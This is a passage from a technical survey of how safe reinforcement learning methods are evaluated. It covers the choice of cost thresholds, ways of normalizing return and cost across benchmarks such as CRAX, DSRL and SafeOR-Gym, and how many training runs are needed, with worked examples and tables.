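| CPO | 0.96 (99%) | 8.3 (54%) | −1.3 (86%) | 0.29 (69%) |
| C-TRPO | 0.54 (97%) | 11 (69%) | −2.2 (88%) | 1.2 (66%) |

On both tasks, C-TRPO moves from last to first and TRPO-Lagrangian from first to last. The narrow gaps, such as the one between C-TRPO and RCPO on Point Goal at a threshold of 15, are well within the spreads, but C-TRPO's improvement is not.

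C-TRPO and CPO probably gain so much because of their recovery steps, which only lower cost. With a threshold of 0, any violation triggers one, so on a task with regular violations they spend much of training lowering cost rather than raising return. Wagner and colleagues checked this on Car Circle by measuring the angle between each update and the direction that would raise return fastest. With a threshold of 0, the angle was 90 degrees or more for most CPO and C-TRPO updates.

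Wagner and colleagues conclude that the looser threshold makes the baselines much less safe without a matching gain in reward, particularly on easier tasks such as Car Circle. Their results for TRPO-Lagrangian and RCPO support this. But on Car Circle, safe reward rose almost ninefold for CPO and twentyfold for C-TRPO, even though this measure counts every episode with a violation as 0.

Their conclusion has better support on Swimmer Velocity, where fewer than 1% of each of the four methods' episodes were clean with a threshold of 15. Safe reward was therefore close to 0 however much reward a method earned, so it is a poor measure for comparing methods when the threshold permits some violations in every episode.

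SB-TRPO, the method Wagner and colleagues propose, has no threshold setting, so its results stayed the same when the baselines' threshold changed. On Point Push, it has the highest safe reward of the five methods when the baselines train with a threshold of 0. When they train with a threshold of 15, it falls to third, behind C-TRPO and RCPO, although it still has a higher percentage of clean episodes (79%, against 58% and 60%).

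Tomilin and colleagues retrained PPO-Lagrangian on CRAX tasks with thresholds of 15, 25 and 35. As mentioned earlier, tightening the threshold cost more return than loosening it gained. Theory predicts this shape. Let $V(d)$ be the best return possible at threshold $d$. An operator could toss a coin before each episode and use either the best policy for 15 or the best policy for 35. The average cost would then be at most 25, and the return would be halfway between the two. The best policy for 25 must do at least as well, so

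$$V(25) - V(15) \;\ge\; V(35) - V(25).$$

Since Tomilin and colleagues varied the threshold for only one method, their test cannot reveal whether methods change places.

### One threshold for all tasks, or one for each

Li, Ruan and Geng (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference*, argue that the threshold should depend on the task because a single threshold would make easy tasks trivial or hard tasks impossible. They set it to 5 for three locomotion tasks, 20 for Goal, 35 for Push and 40 for Button, then repeated the comparison with a threshold of 20 for every task.

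Their method, PbCRL, learns what counts as unsafe from comparisons between episodes and from labels marking each episode safe or unsafe. RLSF and PPO-BT also infer the constraint from such feedback. PPO-Lagrangian trains on the true cost, so it should do best. Each cell gives return, then cost:

| Method | Push, threshold 35 | Push, threshold 20 | Button, threshold 40 | Button, threshold 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
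| PPO-Lagrangian | 4.77, 36.2 | 1.81, 19.8 | 8.96, 38.3 | 2.62, 18.5 |
| PbCRL | 3.20, 34.9 | 1.77, 20.7 | 8.73, 37.5 | 1.78, 19.1 |
| PPO-BT | 4.09, 41.9 | 1.90, 28.2 | 9.01, 50.8 | 1.97, 25.7 |
| RLSF | 1.07, 20.1 | 0.73, 14.4 | −2.01, 4.3 | −2.73, 3.4 |

Li and colleagues describe the returns at a threshold of 20 as near zero and the methods as indistinguishable. PPO-Lagrangian's return did fall steeply, by 62% on Push and 71% on Button. But on Button, the gap between PPO-Lagrangian and PbCRL grew from 0.23 to 0.84, and RLSF remained far behind both. Without spreads for the runs at 20, a reader cannot tell whether the wider gap is real. On the locomotion tasks, the uniform threshold was four times looser than the original, but it raised PPO-Lagrangian's return by at most about 7%.

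If methods that exceed the cost threshold are disqualified, first place changes on three of the five tasks whose threshold changed. On Push, PbCRL ranks first at a threshold of 35 because PPO-Lagrangian exceeds it by 1.2. At 20, PPO-Lagrangian meets the threshold and ranks first, because the only method with a higher return, PPO-BT, exceeds it by 8.2. On Humanoid, PbCRL ranks first at 5 because PPO-Lagrangian exceeds the threshold by 0.03, but PPO-Lagrangian ranks first at 20. On HalfCheetah at 20, only RLSF meets the threshold, so it ranks first despite having the lowest return of the four methods.

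If the evaluator lets a policy exceed the limit by 5%, all three reversals disappear. PPO-Lagrangian then ranks first on all six tasks at both sets of thresholds, as expected of the only method that trains on the true cost. The reversals therefore came from the strict pass mark, not from retraining. But the tolerance is also a choice. With a threshold of 25, a 5% tolerance gives a pass mark of 26.25, which would put FOCOPS first on Point Goal at Level 1 but not at Level 3. The evaluator should set the tolerance before seeing the results.

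The main argument for task-specific thresholds is that they make a benchmark more informative. It does not show that Button should have a threshold eight times that of a walking task. If a real application allows at most 20 collisions, that limit still applies when the task is harder, and a low return is the correct result to report.

### Thresholds that do not bind

A threshold tests a safety method only if a method that ignores cost would exceed it. Plain PPO, which ignores cost, stayed below the threshold on two of the eight CRAX tasks at Level 1. Its cost was 20.2 on Humanoid Height, where a humanoid moves under a low ceiling, and 15.0 on Walker Pathway, where a two-legged robot steps around hazards. It also stayed below the threshold on Walker Pathway at Level 2, with a cost of 21.8. Under the usual rule, plain PPO ranks first on Humanoid Height at Level 1 and on Walker Pathway at Level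 2, ahead of every method designed for safety.

Differences in return on such tasks are little evidence of how well a method handles a constraint. PPO-Lagrangian starts with a multiplier of 0, and its average episode cost never exceeded the threshold on these two tasks at Level 1, so it should have behaved much like plain PPO. Its return was slightly higher than PPO's on Walker Pathway (8,974 against 8,262) but little more than half of PPO's on Humanoid Height (2,793 against 5,230). The cost threshold of 25 can't explain the gap on Humanoid Height, though chance or some detail of the implementation could.

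Whether a cost threshold binds depends on both its value and the task. A threshold of 15 would bind on Humanoid Height and be borderline on Walker Pathway.

### Very strict limits and methods that adapt

Offline methods learn only from a fixed set of recorded episodes. FISOR is an offline method that aims to satisfy hard constraints. It uses the recordings to identify the largest region in which the agent can stay safe. *Conditional Sequence Modeling for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Bai, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared FISOR with nine other methods, including the paper's own, RCDT.

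The evaluation on eight tasks from the BulletSafetyGym simulator used cost thresholds of 10, 20 and 40 and averaged the results. It counted a method as safe if its cost, divided by the threshold, averaged below 1. RCDT then has the highest return of any safe method on six tasks and FISOR on none, although FISOR is safe on all eight. If the limit is lowered from 1 to 0.1, FISOR ranks first on six tasks and RCDT on one.

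That recalculation puts RCDT at a disadvantage because it changes only the threshold for passing. RCDT is a sequence model that takes the remaining cost allowance as an input, so an operator could have asked it for a much lower cost without retraining. Bai and colleagues tested no threshold below 10, so it is unknown how well RCDT would have complied.

Their theory gives some reason for doubt. They prove that the gap between the return and cost an operator requests and what the model delivers has an upper bound proportional to

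$$\varepsilon\left(\frac{1}{\alpha} + 2\right)H^2,$$

where $H$ is the episode length, $\varepsilon$ is a limit on how often the environment responds unpredictably at each step, and $\alpha$ is the minimum share of recorded episodes that match the request. If 10% match, the factor in brackets is 12. If 1% match, it is 102. The actual error may be far below the bound, but the guarantee is weakest for strict requests that few recordings satisfy.

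The comparison may also be unfair, because Bai and colleagues trained six methods, including FISOR, separately for each threshold, while the other four, including RCDT, used one policy for all three. Separate training lets a method specialize, so RCDT achieved its results at a disadvantage. Using one policy may have hurt BC-Safe more. BC-Safe imitates only recorded episodes that meet a cost limit, so a single policy cannot add higher-cost, higher-reward episodes when the threshold is looser. RCDT is also tied to a particular threshold, because its training uses a fixed reference cost for each dataset.

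B2R, which Su and colleagues propose, is also a sequence model, but it has to be retrained for each new threshold. It discards recorded episodes whose cost exceeds the threshold and relabels the rest as if each had started with that full allowance.

An evaluator can separate the two advantages by running two comparisons. In the first, every method trains a separate policy for each threshold, even if it could adapt to different thresholds. In the second, every method uses a single policy for all thresholds. A developer with one fixed limit needs only the first comparison, while the second matters more to an operator whose limit changes from site to site.

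### Zero or a positive threshold

A positive threshold permits harm by design. A Lagrangian method with a threshold of 25 raises its cost toward 25 whenever that earns more return, so the remaining violations follow from the training objective. Wagner and colleagues reject positive thresholds for catastrophic harms. They also object that using such a threshold mixes up the safety requirement with a setting that developers tune to get good results.

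However, training with a threshold of 0 did not eliminate harm. On Wagner and colleagues' Point Goal task, mean costs ranged from 8.7 to 110, so all eleven methods would have failed a pass mark of 0. C-TRPO had the highest share of clean episodes (88%) and the lowest return (−2.5). Wagner and colleagues suggest that rare cost signals and noisy estimates limit all the methods, and they recommend additional safeguards when a policy is deployed.

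Tomilin and colleagues argue that the threshold should depend on the application, since perfect safety may be unattainable for a car among unpredictable pedestrians, while control of a nuclear reactor leaves no room for error. A positive threshold suits harms like wear or energy use. Where a single violation is unacceptable, the threshold should stay at zero even if every method fails to meet it, because raising it until a policy passes does not make that policy safe enough.

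A positive threshold does not guarantee a useful policy either. On the hardest level of Spider Lift, where a six-legged robot must walk with certain feet off the floor, every method that met the threshold of 25 had a return of 0.1 or less, compared with 15.6 for plain PPO. Those methods had costs below 2, so they seem to have failed to learn the task, and a looser threshold would probably not have helped.

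### A procedure for choosing and reporting the threshold

1. **Justify the number before seeing results.** State what the limit means in the application and for how long an episode lasts. CRAX uses 25 for episodes of 200 to 2,000 steps. If each unsafe step cost 1, that would allow 12.5% unsafe steps in the shortest episodes and 1.25% in the longest.
2. **Check that it binds.** Run a method that ignores cost. If it passes, report the task as a test of return only. Check too whether any method earns a useful return within the limit.
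3. **Vary it in both ways.** For finished policies, list every pass mark at which first place changes. For methods, retrain all of them at several thresholds, such as half the chosen value, the value itself and double.
4. **Report the margin with an interval.** The margin is the threshold minus the measured cost. If the interval around it includes zero, call the result undecided.

On Li and colleagues' Push task, with a cost threshold of 35 and five seeds, PPO-Lagrangian's cost was 36.2 ± 5.0 and PbCRL's was 34.9 ± 3.1. If those spreads are standard deviations across seeds, the 95% intervals for the average cost run from about 30 to 42 and from 31 to 39, so neither method clearly passes or fails. PPO-BT's cost was 41.9 ± 5.7, but its interval, from 34.8 to 48.9, just includes the threshold, so its failure is not quite certain. Only RLSF, with an interval from about 16 to 24, clearly meets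 the threshold.

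## Normalizing return and cost and weighing one against the other

A good return is about 37 on CRAX's Point Goal and about 9,000 on its Walker Pathway, so Point Goal would barely affect a plain average of the two. Costs differ just as widely. Evaluators therefore normalize (rescale) returns and costs so that they can compare or average them across tasks.

Within one task, dividing every return by the same positive number cannot change the order of the methods. Normalization matters when the evaluator averages over tasks or thresholds, combines return and cost in one score, or uses a scale that depends on which methods are in the comparison.

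### Scaling by a reference agent

Ray and colleagues express Safety Gym results relative to plain PPO. They record PPO's return, cost and cost rate in each environment, then compute for every training run

$$\bar J_R = \frac{J_R}{J_R^{\text{PPO}}}, \qquad \bar M_C = \frac{\max(0,\; J_C - d)}{\max(10^{-6},\; J_C^{\text{PPO}} - d)}, \qquad \bar\rho = \frac{\rho}{\rho^{\text{PPO}}}.$$

The cost rate $\rho$ is the total cost of training divided by the number of training steps. The averages over all 18 environments were:

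| Method | Return | Violation | Cost rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRPO | 1.094 | 1.132 | 1.004 |
| PPO | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| CPO | 0.784 | 0.593 | 0.646 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 0.331 | 0.018 | 0.265 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 0.240 | 0.026 | 0.245 |

Ray and colleagues rank one method above another only if it is better on both return and cost rate, so these averages leave the two Lagrangian methods unranked. On the six environments they recommend for small computing budgets, however, TRPO-Lagrangian ranks first, with a return of 0.565 against 0.380 and a cost rate of 0.322 against 0.323. That order depends on a 0.001 difference in cost rate, which is meaningless with three seeds per environment.

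The violation score depends heavily on how far PPO's cost exceeds the threshold. At a threshold of 25, a method with a cost of 27 scores 0.01 if PPO's cost is 225, but 0.4 if PPO's cost is 30. If PPO already meets the threshold, the denominator falls to one millionth, and a method with a cost of 26 scores a million. Plain PPO met the threshold on the easiest level of CRAX's Humanoid Height, so a single small overshoot there would dominate any average that included it.

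The scheme also assumes that PPO is an equally good reference on every task. In Ray and colleagues' tests, TRPO earned 1.436 times PPO's return with the simple Point robot but only 0.688 times with the four-legged Doggo. Suppose method A scores 0.60 on a Point task and 0.20 on a Doggo task, while method B scores 0.40 and 0.35. A leads on average, 0.40 to 0.375. If TRPO were the reference, with those same ratios to PPO, B would lead, 0.39 to 0.35.

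Dividing by a reference return also requires that return to be positive. In the generator-scheduling task of *SafeOR-Gym*, return is the negative of the money spent. CPO's return was −236,553 and TRPO-Lagrangian's was −218,334. With CPO as the reference, TRPO-Lagrangian would score 0.92, below CPO's 1, although it spent less. *R2R2* (2026), a paper on reusing training experience, avoids this by dividing the improvement over the baseline by the baseline's absolute value, then adding 1. TRPO-Lagrangian would then score 1.08. But a baseline close to zero still inflates every difference. *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning via Optimal Adversary Aware Policy Optimization* (2025) instead scores a random policy as 0 and a standard policy as 1. This works for negative returns as long as the standard policy clearly beats the random one.

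### What the cost rate adds

Ray and colleagues prefer the cost rate to a measure of overshoot because equal amounts of total cost usually mean equal risk, whether or not an episode exceeded its threshold. With 1,000-step episodes and a threshold of 25, a cost rate of 0.025 means training episodes averaged a cost of 25, just meeting the constraint.

Cost rate can rank methods differently from the cumulative violation that Tomilin and colleagues use, which counts only cost above the threshold. Suppose method A has a cost of 50 for the first fifth of training and 0 afterward, while method B has a cost of 25 throughout. B looks safer by cumulative violation (0 versus 0.2 for A), but A looks safer by cost rate (0.010 versus 0.025 for B). Cost rate is the better guide if every unsafe step during training can hurt someone, while cumulative violation is better if harm within the threshold is acceptable.

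A longer run can also lower the cost rate while adding harm. If 5% of steps are unsafe in the first million and 2% in the next nine million, the rate falls from 0.050 to 0.023, but the total number of unsafe steps rises from 50,000 to 230,000. Ray and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is imperfect when run lengths differ greatly, and that the rate does not distinguish steady costs from large swings.

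### Dividing cost by the threshold

Liu, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *Datasets and Benchmarks for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning*, introduced DSRL, a collection of recorded episodes for 38 tasks. Their scores for a policy with return $R$ and cost $C$ are

$$R_{\text{norm}} = \frac{R - r_{\min}}{r_{\max} - r_{\min}}, \qquad C_{\text{norm}} = \frac{C + \epsilon}{d + \epsilon}.$$

Here $r_{\min}$ and $r_{\max}$ are the lowest and highest returns observed for the task, and $\epsilon$ is a small number that prevents division by zero. The paper's formula for return also multiplies by 100, but the results tables omit this factor. Scores can fall outside 0 to 1. One method reached 1.05 on a running task, and two scored −1.01 on another.

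Liu and colleagues keep the minimum and maximum returns used for normalization fixed for each task, even when a researcher filters the recorded episodes. Otherwise, removing the best episodes would raise every method's normalized score. For example, a return of 300 scores 0.75 on a scale from 0 to 400, but it would score 1.0 if the scale ended at the best remaining episode and that episode had a return of 300.

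The cost score measures overshoot relative to the threshold, so it treats a cost of 20 at a threshold of 10 and a cost of 80 at a threshold of 40 as equally bad. When the threshold is 0, $\epsilon$ sets the scale, so a cost of 1 scores 2 if $\epsilon$ is 1 and 11 if $\epsilon$ is 0.1.

Liu and colleagues evaluate each method at three thresholds and average the scores, to reward methods that cope with different safety requirements. They call a method safe if its average cost score is below 1. A policy with a constant cost of 20 scores 2, 1 and 0.5 at thresholds of 10, 20 and 40. The average is 1.17, so the policy counts as unsafe although it meets two of the three limits. A method with costs of 11, 22 and 20 at the same thresholds would exceed two limits but count as safe, because its average is 0.9.

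For a policy with constant cost $C$, the average score (ignoring $\epsilon$) is

$$\frac{C}{3}\left(\frac{1}{10} + \frac{1}{20} + \frac{1}{40}\right) = \frac{C}{17.1}.$$

Each unit of cost counts four times as much at the strictest threshold as at the loosest, so the effective pass mark is about 17, below the average threshold of 23. For the Safety-Gymnasium tasks, with thresholds of 20, 40 and 80, it is about 34.

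This affects a published ranking. BC-All imitates all the recorded episodes, so its cost is the same at all three thresholds. On CarPush2, where a car pushes a box past hazards, its cost score of 0.90 implies a cost of about 31. That meets the two looser thresholds but exceeds the strictest by more than 50%. BC-All still counts as safe, and it ranks first on the task because it has the highest return of the methods that do. On CarGoal2, its score of 1.05 implies a cost of about 36, which meets the same two thresholds, but it counts as unsafe.

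Averaging over three thresholds is still common. Bai and colleagues call it the standard protocol, and *Beyond Hard Constraints* (2026) also uses it. But *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance* (2026) uses the same benchmark with a single limit, 10 for Safety-Gymnasium and 5 for the other two simulators. A Safety-Gymnasium policy with a constant cost of 31 would score 3.1 with the single limit and 0.90 with the three-threshold average, so DSRL scores from different papers are comparable only if the papers use the same thresholds.

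### Scaling to the range of the compared methods

The version of *SafeOR-Gym* published in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* in 2026 rescales return and cost to the range seen among the compared methods in each environment. It then combines them with a weight $\alpha$:

$$\tilde R_i = \frac{R_i - R_{\min}}{R_{\max} - R_{\min}}, \qquad \tilde C_i = \frac{C_i - C_{\min}}{C_{\max} - C_{\min}}, \qquad S_i(\alpha) = \alpha \tilde R_i - (1-\alpha)\tilde C_i.$$

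The evaluation uses 101 values of $\alpha$, from 0 (only cost counts) to 1 (only return counts) in steps of 0.01.

Take methods A (return 90, cost 40) and B (return 70, cost 20) from the earlier example. At $\alpha = 0.5$, their order depends on which third method is in the comparison:

| Third method (return, cost) | A: scaled return, cost | B: scaled return, cost | A's score | B's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
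| None | 1, 1 | 0, 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (95, 220) | 0.8, 0.1 | 0, 0 | 0.35 | 0 |
| (10, 15) | 1, 1 | 0.75, 0.2 | 0 | 0.275 |

A and B are unchanged, and the third method scores 0 in both cases, but the amount of return that cancels one unit of cost changes. At $\alpha = 0.5$, this amount is the range of returns divided by the range of costs. The very unsafe third method widens the range of costs, so the ratio is 25/200, or 0.125. The safe third method with very low return widens the range of returns, so the ratio is 80/25, or 3.2. A has 20 more return and 20 more cost than B, so A ranks above B whenever the ratio is below 1.

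If the comparison has only two methods, and one has both the higher return and the higher cost, the sizes of the gaps don't affect the ranking. The method with the higher return ranks first when $\alpha$ is above 0.5, whether its extra cost is 1 or 1 million.

One advantage of range scaling over a fixed threshold is that rescaling the costs does not change the score. In SafeOR-Gym, some costs are penalties whose size depends on coefficients the designer chose. If a designer doubled all the coefficients in an environment, a policy's cost could rise from 20 to 40 without any change in behavior. The policy would then fail a threshold of 25, but its range-scaled score would stay the same.

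### Which methods won in SafeOR-Gym

SafeOR-Gym's main results cover eight methods on eight industrial planning cases, with a cost limit of 25 and ten evaluation episodes. The best-performing method is the one with the highest score at the most values of $\alpha$. The table below compares these winners with those under the usual rule, shown in the last column. The ranges of $\alpha$ follow from the published average returns and costs.

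| Case | Best performing | Its cost | First place as $\alpha$ rises | Highest return with cost up to 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inventory management | CRPO | 0 | No change | CRPO |
| Compressor maintenance | SAC-Lagrangian and SAC-PID, tied | 11,461 | TRPO-Lagrangian to 0.35, FOCOPS to 0.60, then both SAC methods | TRPO-Lagrangian |
| Compressor maintenance with randomness | TRPO-Lagrangian | 21 | CPO to 0.06, TRPO-Lagrangian to 0.59, then SAC-Lagrangian | TRPO-Lagrangian |
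| Generator scheduling | FOCOPS | 0 | FOCOPS to 0.91, then TRPO-Lagrangian | TRPO-Lagrangian |
| Grid batteries | SAC-Lagrangian | 0.03 | No change above 0 | SAC-Lagrangian |
| Blending raw materials | FOCOPS | 180 | FOCOPS to 0.50, then SAC-Lagrangian | None |
| Chemical plant | TRPO-Lagrangian | 71 | No change | None |
| Chemical plant with equipment assignment | TRPO-Lagrangian | 71 | TRPO-Lagrangian until close to 1, then DDPG-Lagrangian | None |

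TRPO-Lagrangian performs best in three cases, FOCOPS and SAC-Lagrangian in two each, and CRPO and SAC-PID in one each. These counts add up to nine because of the tie. Under the usual rule, TRPO-Lagrangian also wins three cases, but FOCOPS wins none.

The score can rank methods first even when they far exceed the cost limit, as in the compressor case. Return there is the negative of the money spent on production and outside purchases, and the best plan that respects all the constraints has a return of −1,222. The two SAC methods had a higher return, −274, but SafeOR-Gym reports that they also had the highest rates of maintenance failure and unmet demand, and their cost was 458 times the limit. They count as best performing because they lead at 40 values of $\alpha$, against 36 for TRPO-Lagrangian and 25 for FOCOPS. Averaging each method's score over all values of $\alpha$ would put FOCOPS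 first, though its cost is 616. Only TRPO-Lagrangian, with a cost of 19.9, meets the limit.

*SafeOR-Gym* warns that normalization can make large violations look small. In the compressor case, DDPG-Lagrangian has the highest cost, 11,676, which stretches the scale so much that FOCOPS's cost of 616, about 25 times the limit, becomes 0.05. DDPG-Lagrangian also has the lowest return and never comes close to ranking first, but including it can change which method does. At $\alpha = 0.3$, TRPO-Lagrangian leads FOCOPS by 0.090 to 0.082, but FOCOPS leads if DDPG-Lagrangian is left out of the comparison.

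When return and cost are blended, FOCOPS ranks first at 51 values of $\alpha$ and SAC-Lagrangian at 50, although their costs are 180 and 33,597. SAC-Lagrangian has the highest return and the highest cost, while FOCOPS has the lowest or close to the lowest of both, so the comparison is effectively between these two methods.

The score also doesn't depend on the cost limit of 25. In generator scheduling, FOCOPS has a cost of 0 and TRPO-Lagrangian a cost of 9.2, so both are within the limit. TRPO-Lagrangian has the higher return, but FOCOPS ranks above it at most values of $\alpha$ because lowering cost still raises the score when cost is already below the limit.

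SafeOR-Gym reports three further cases separately. CRPO performs best in two, a version of generator scheduling with a transmission network and a power system expansion task, with a cost of 0 in both. In the expansion task, however, DDPG-Lagrangian ranks first at high values of $\alpha$, with a cost of 689,140. FOCOPS performs best in the third case, production at an air separation plant. Its cost of 11,748 is the lowest of any method there, so no method is close to safe on that task.

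### One score or the Pareto-efficient set

An evaluator can avoid choosing $\alpha$ by reporting the set of Pareto-efficient methods instead of a weighted score. A method is in this set if no other method does at least as well on both return and cost and better on at least one. Adding a third method can remove A or B from the set, but it cannot change how A and B compare with each other. Rescaling return or cost does not change the set, as long as higher values stay higher.

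The Pareto-efficient set can also include useful methods that never rank first under a weighted score. In the compressor case with randomness, P3O has a return of −1,179 and a cost of 939. An operator who could accept a cost of 1,000 should choose it, because every method with a higher return has a cost of at least 8,600. But at every value of $\alpha$, either TRPO-Lagrangian or SAC-Lagrangian scores higher than P3O.

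But the Pareto-efficient set often doesn't determine which method to choose. Five of the eight methods are Pareto-efficient in that case, including SAC-Lagrangian, with a cost of 11,521. Tiny differences can also put a method in the set. With the grid batteries, TRPO-Lagrangian's return is more than 21,000 lower than SAC-Lagrangian's, but it is Pareto-efficient because its cost is 0.02, compared with 0.03 for SAC-Lagrangian. TRPO-Lagrangian is Pareto-efficient in seven of the eight cases but meets the cost limit in only five.

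For safety comparisons, it makes sense to apply the threshold first, as Liu and colleagues do in their evaluation criteria by putting compliance with safety constraints ahead of return. An evaluator can plot all the methods, mark the threshold, and compare returns among those that meet it. If harm below the threshold still matters, the Pareto-efficient methods within the limit show how much return they give up for less harm. A weighted score is useful when someone has to choose automatically among many policies and can justify the weight given to harm.

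The weight on cost should be set in the original units. If one unit of cost counts as much as two units of return, A scores 90 − 80 = 10 and B scores 70 − 40 = 30, so B ranks above A whichever other methods are included. If only cost above the threshold of 25 counts, A scores 90 − 30 = 60 and B scores 70, so B's lead shrinks from 20 to 10. A reader who disagrees with the weight can recompute the scores with another.

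### Choosing fixed reference points

An evaluator who needs to normalize should fix the reference points before the comparison and publish them with the raw returns and costs. DSRL's task extremes are fixed in advance, and published PPO results can be used the same way if later papers reuse the numbers instead of training their own PPO. If the reference points come from the methods being compared, each new method can change the old scores.

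SafeOR-Gym already has a better reference for return. Because its tasks are planning problems, an optimization solver can compute the best return possible while obeying the constraints. In inventory management, the optimal return is 11,266. CRPO's return of 7,599 scores 1 under range scaling because it is the highest of the eight methods, but is only 67% of the optimum. A classical rule that orders a fixed quantity whenever stock runs low reached 10,949.

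Comparing returns with a solved optimum also reveals any that are suspiciously high. In the compressor case, three methods besides FOCOPS had a higher return than the best legal plan, which is possible only by breaking constraints. Most robot tasks have no solved optimum, so evaluators need fixed reference points, such as a published random policy scored as 0 and a published unconstrained policy scored as 1. Cost is simpler to normalize, because dividing it by the threshold makes 1 the pass mark on every task, provided the threshold is above zero and the evaluator reports each threshold separately.

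## Deciding how many runs are enough

Every score discussed so far is an average over a few training runs, and another few runs would have given a different average. The number of runs needed to trust the order of two methods depends on how much scores vary between runs and on the smallest difference between the methods that matters.

### Why more episodes cannot replace more runs

A measured average cost is uncertain for two reasons. Each training run produces a different policy, and each policy has a different cost from one episode to the next. Let $\sigma_{\text{run}}$ be the standard deviation of true average cost between policies, and $\sigma_{\text{ep}}$ the standard deviation between episodes of one policy. With $n$ runs and $m$ evaluation episodes per run, the variance of the overall average is

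$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar C) = \frac{\sigma_{\text{run}}^2}{n} + \frac{\sigma_{\text{ep}}^2}{n\,m}.$$

More episodes shrink only the second term. Suppose $\sigma_{\text{run}}$ is 10 and $\sigma_{\text{ep}}$ is 30. The standard error, which is the square root of this variance, is then:

| Runs | Episodes per run | Total episodes | Standard error of average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 100 | 500 | 4.7 |
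| 5 | 10,000 | 50,000 | 4.5 |
| 20 | 25 | 500 | 2.6 |

Collecting a hundred times as many episodes from the same five runs barely reduces the standard error, while spreading the original 500 episodes over 20 runs nearly halves it. Treating the 500 episodes from five runs as independent results would give a standard error of 1.4, less than a third of the correct value. *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) avoids this mistake. It evaluates ten policies per method for 1,000 episodes each, but calculates its intervals from ten summaries, one per seed. It also reports the safety rate of the worst seed.

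The formula simplifies one that Reveron-Fonseca (2026) used in *Memory or a Clock?* to separate the effects of seeds, maps and evaluation noise. Reveron-Fonseca trained two kinds of agent on a small grid-world task with 30 seeds each, then evaluated every saved policy three more times. About ten seeds, shared by both kinds of agent, would be enough to detect a 10-point gap in final success rate. A yes-or-no verdict on whether the agent had learned the task would need about a hundred, because 76% of the variation in that verdict came from evaluation noise.

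Labeling each run safe or unsafe can cause the same problem. With a cost threshold of 25, a policy with a true cost of 24 may be labeled safe in one evaluation and unsafe in the next. More episodes do help here, and so does recording the cost along with the label.

### The seed study in CRAX

Tomilin and colleagues trained their eight methods with 20 seeds on the easiest level of each CRAX task and measured how the 95% confidence interval around the final score narrowed as they added seeds. They averaged the interval's half-width over tasks, methods, return and cost. It was about 90% of the mean with two seeds, 40% with three and 22% with five.

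They describe the gains after five seeds as small, and chose ten for their main comparison. Part of that pattern is arithmetic. The standard interval for a small sample is

$$\bar x \pm t_{n-1}\,\frac{s}{\sqrt{n}},$$

where $s$ is the standard deviation across runs and $t_{n-1}$ is a factor that is very large for tiny samples. The multiplier $t_{n-1}/\sqrt{n}$ is 9.0 for two runs, 2.5 for three, 1.2 for five, 0.72 for ten and 0.47 for twenty. Going from five runs to ten therefore still narrows a typical interval by about two fifths, which can settle a close comparison.

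Individual tasks also differ widely from the average. With ten seeds, the half-width was about 5% on Point Goal and Point Circle but about 30% on Point Push, Spider Lift and Walker Pathway. The hardest tasks were still near 30% with twenty seeds, because training occasionally fails to produce a useful policy. On Point Push, three of the methods had returns between 25 and 34 at one setting. An uncertainty of 30% is 8 to 10 points there, about as large as the whole range, so ten seeds are too few to rank those three with much confidence.

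On Reacher Reach and Point Push, the interval was narrower with three seeds than with twenty because the first three runs happened to have similar scores and later scores differed. Even if one run in five fails, three runs will all succeed 51% of the time, producing similar scores and a narrow interval.

For safety, expressing uncertainty as a percentage of the mean cost can also be misleading. If the mean cost is 1 and the threshold is 25, an uncertainty of 1 is 100% of the mean but doesn't affect whether the method meets the threshold. On Point Goal, an uncertainty of only 5% was too large to tell whether the methods with costs near 25 met it.

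### A confidence interval does not show the risk of a bad run

In *Performance Variation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Tanaka and Mahmood (2026) trained PPO and soft actor-critic (SAC) 100 times each on 59 robot-control tasks without safety constraints. They scored each run by its average return over training. The distribution of scores was compatible with a normal curve in only about 32% of cases. Others were lopsided or had two peaks. About 30% of PPO runs failed on a task that requires swinging up a pendulum.

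Suppose that 30% of runs fail and score 0, and the rest score 800. The mean is 560, and with 100 runs its 95% confidence interval is about 488 to 632. No run scores near that range. More runs would narrow the interval but would not make failure less common. The range within one standard deviation of the mean is about 193 to 927, which also excludes every failed run.

As *Minute-Scale Training for Microrobot Navigation* (2026) explains, the standard deviation describes variation between runs, while the confidence interval describes uncertainty about the mean. Tanaka and Mahmood recommend percentiles for the first purpose, since these do not assume any particular shape. Their measure for a task $T$ is

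$$\text{min-max IPR-90} = \frac{P_{95} - P_{5}}{M_T - m_T} \times 100\%,$$

where $P_5$ and $P_{95}$ are the 5th and 95th percentiles of the runs' scores, and $m_T$ and $M_T$ are the lowest and highest scores for the task. On 21 tasks that all the compared methods could learn to some extent, it averaged 29% for PPO, 20% for SAC, 18% for TD-MPC2 and 12% for TD-MPC. The last two are methods that plan with a learned model of the environment.

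Comparing methods by their bad runs instead of their average can change which one ranks first. Over the last 100,000 training steps on 48 tasks, TD-MPC2 had a slightly higher mean normalized return than TD-MPC (48.7 against 48.1), but TD-MPC had the higher 5th percentile (41.6 against 38.7). A low spread alone doesn't show that a method is good, because a method that always fails also has a low spread.

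The distinction matters more under a safety constraint because the constraint applies to each policy rather than to the average of several. Suppose the cost threshold is 25. Every run of method A gives a policy with a cost of 24, while method B gives a cost of 15 in nine runs out of ten and 95 in the tenth. B has the lower mean cost, at 23, but one in ten of its policies has nearly four times the permitted cost. A developer who trains one policy and deploys it without further tests should prefer A. A developer who can train several policies and test each thoroughly may prefer B, since the bad policy would be easy to spot and discard.

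Estimating percentiles takes many runs, as Tanaka and Mahmood acknowledge. With ten runs, there is a 60% chance that none falls in the worst 5% of the method's results.

### What a record without unsafe runs proves

Suppose a method produces an unsafe policy in a share $p$ of training runs. The chance that $n$ independent runs are all safe is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper limit on $p$ is the value at which a clean record would have only a 5% chance:

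$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}.$$

| Runs, none unsafe | Upper limit on the unsafe share |
|---|---|
| 3 | 63% |
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |

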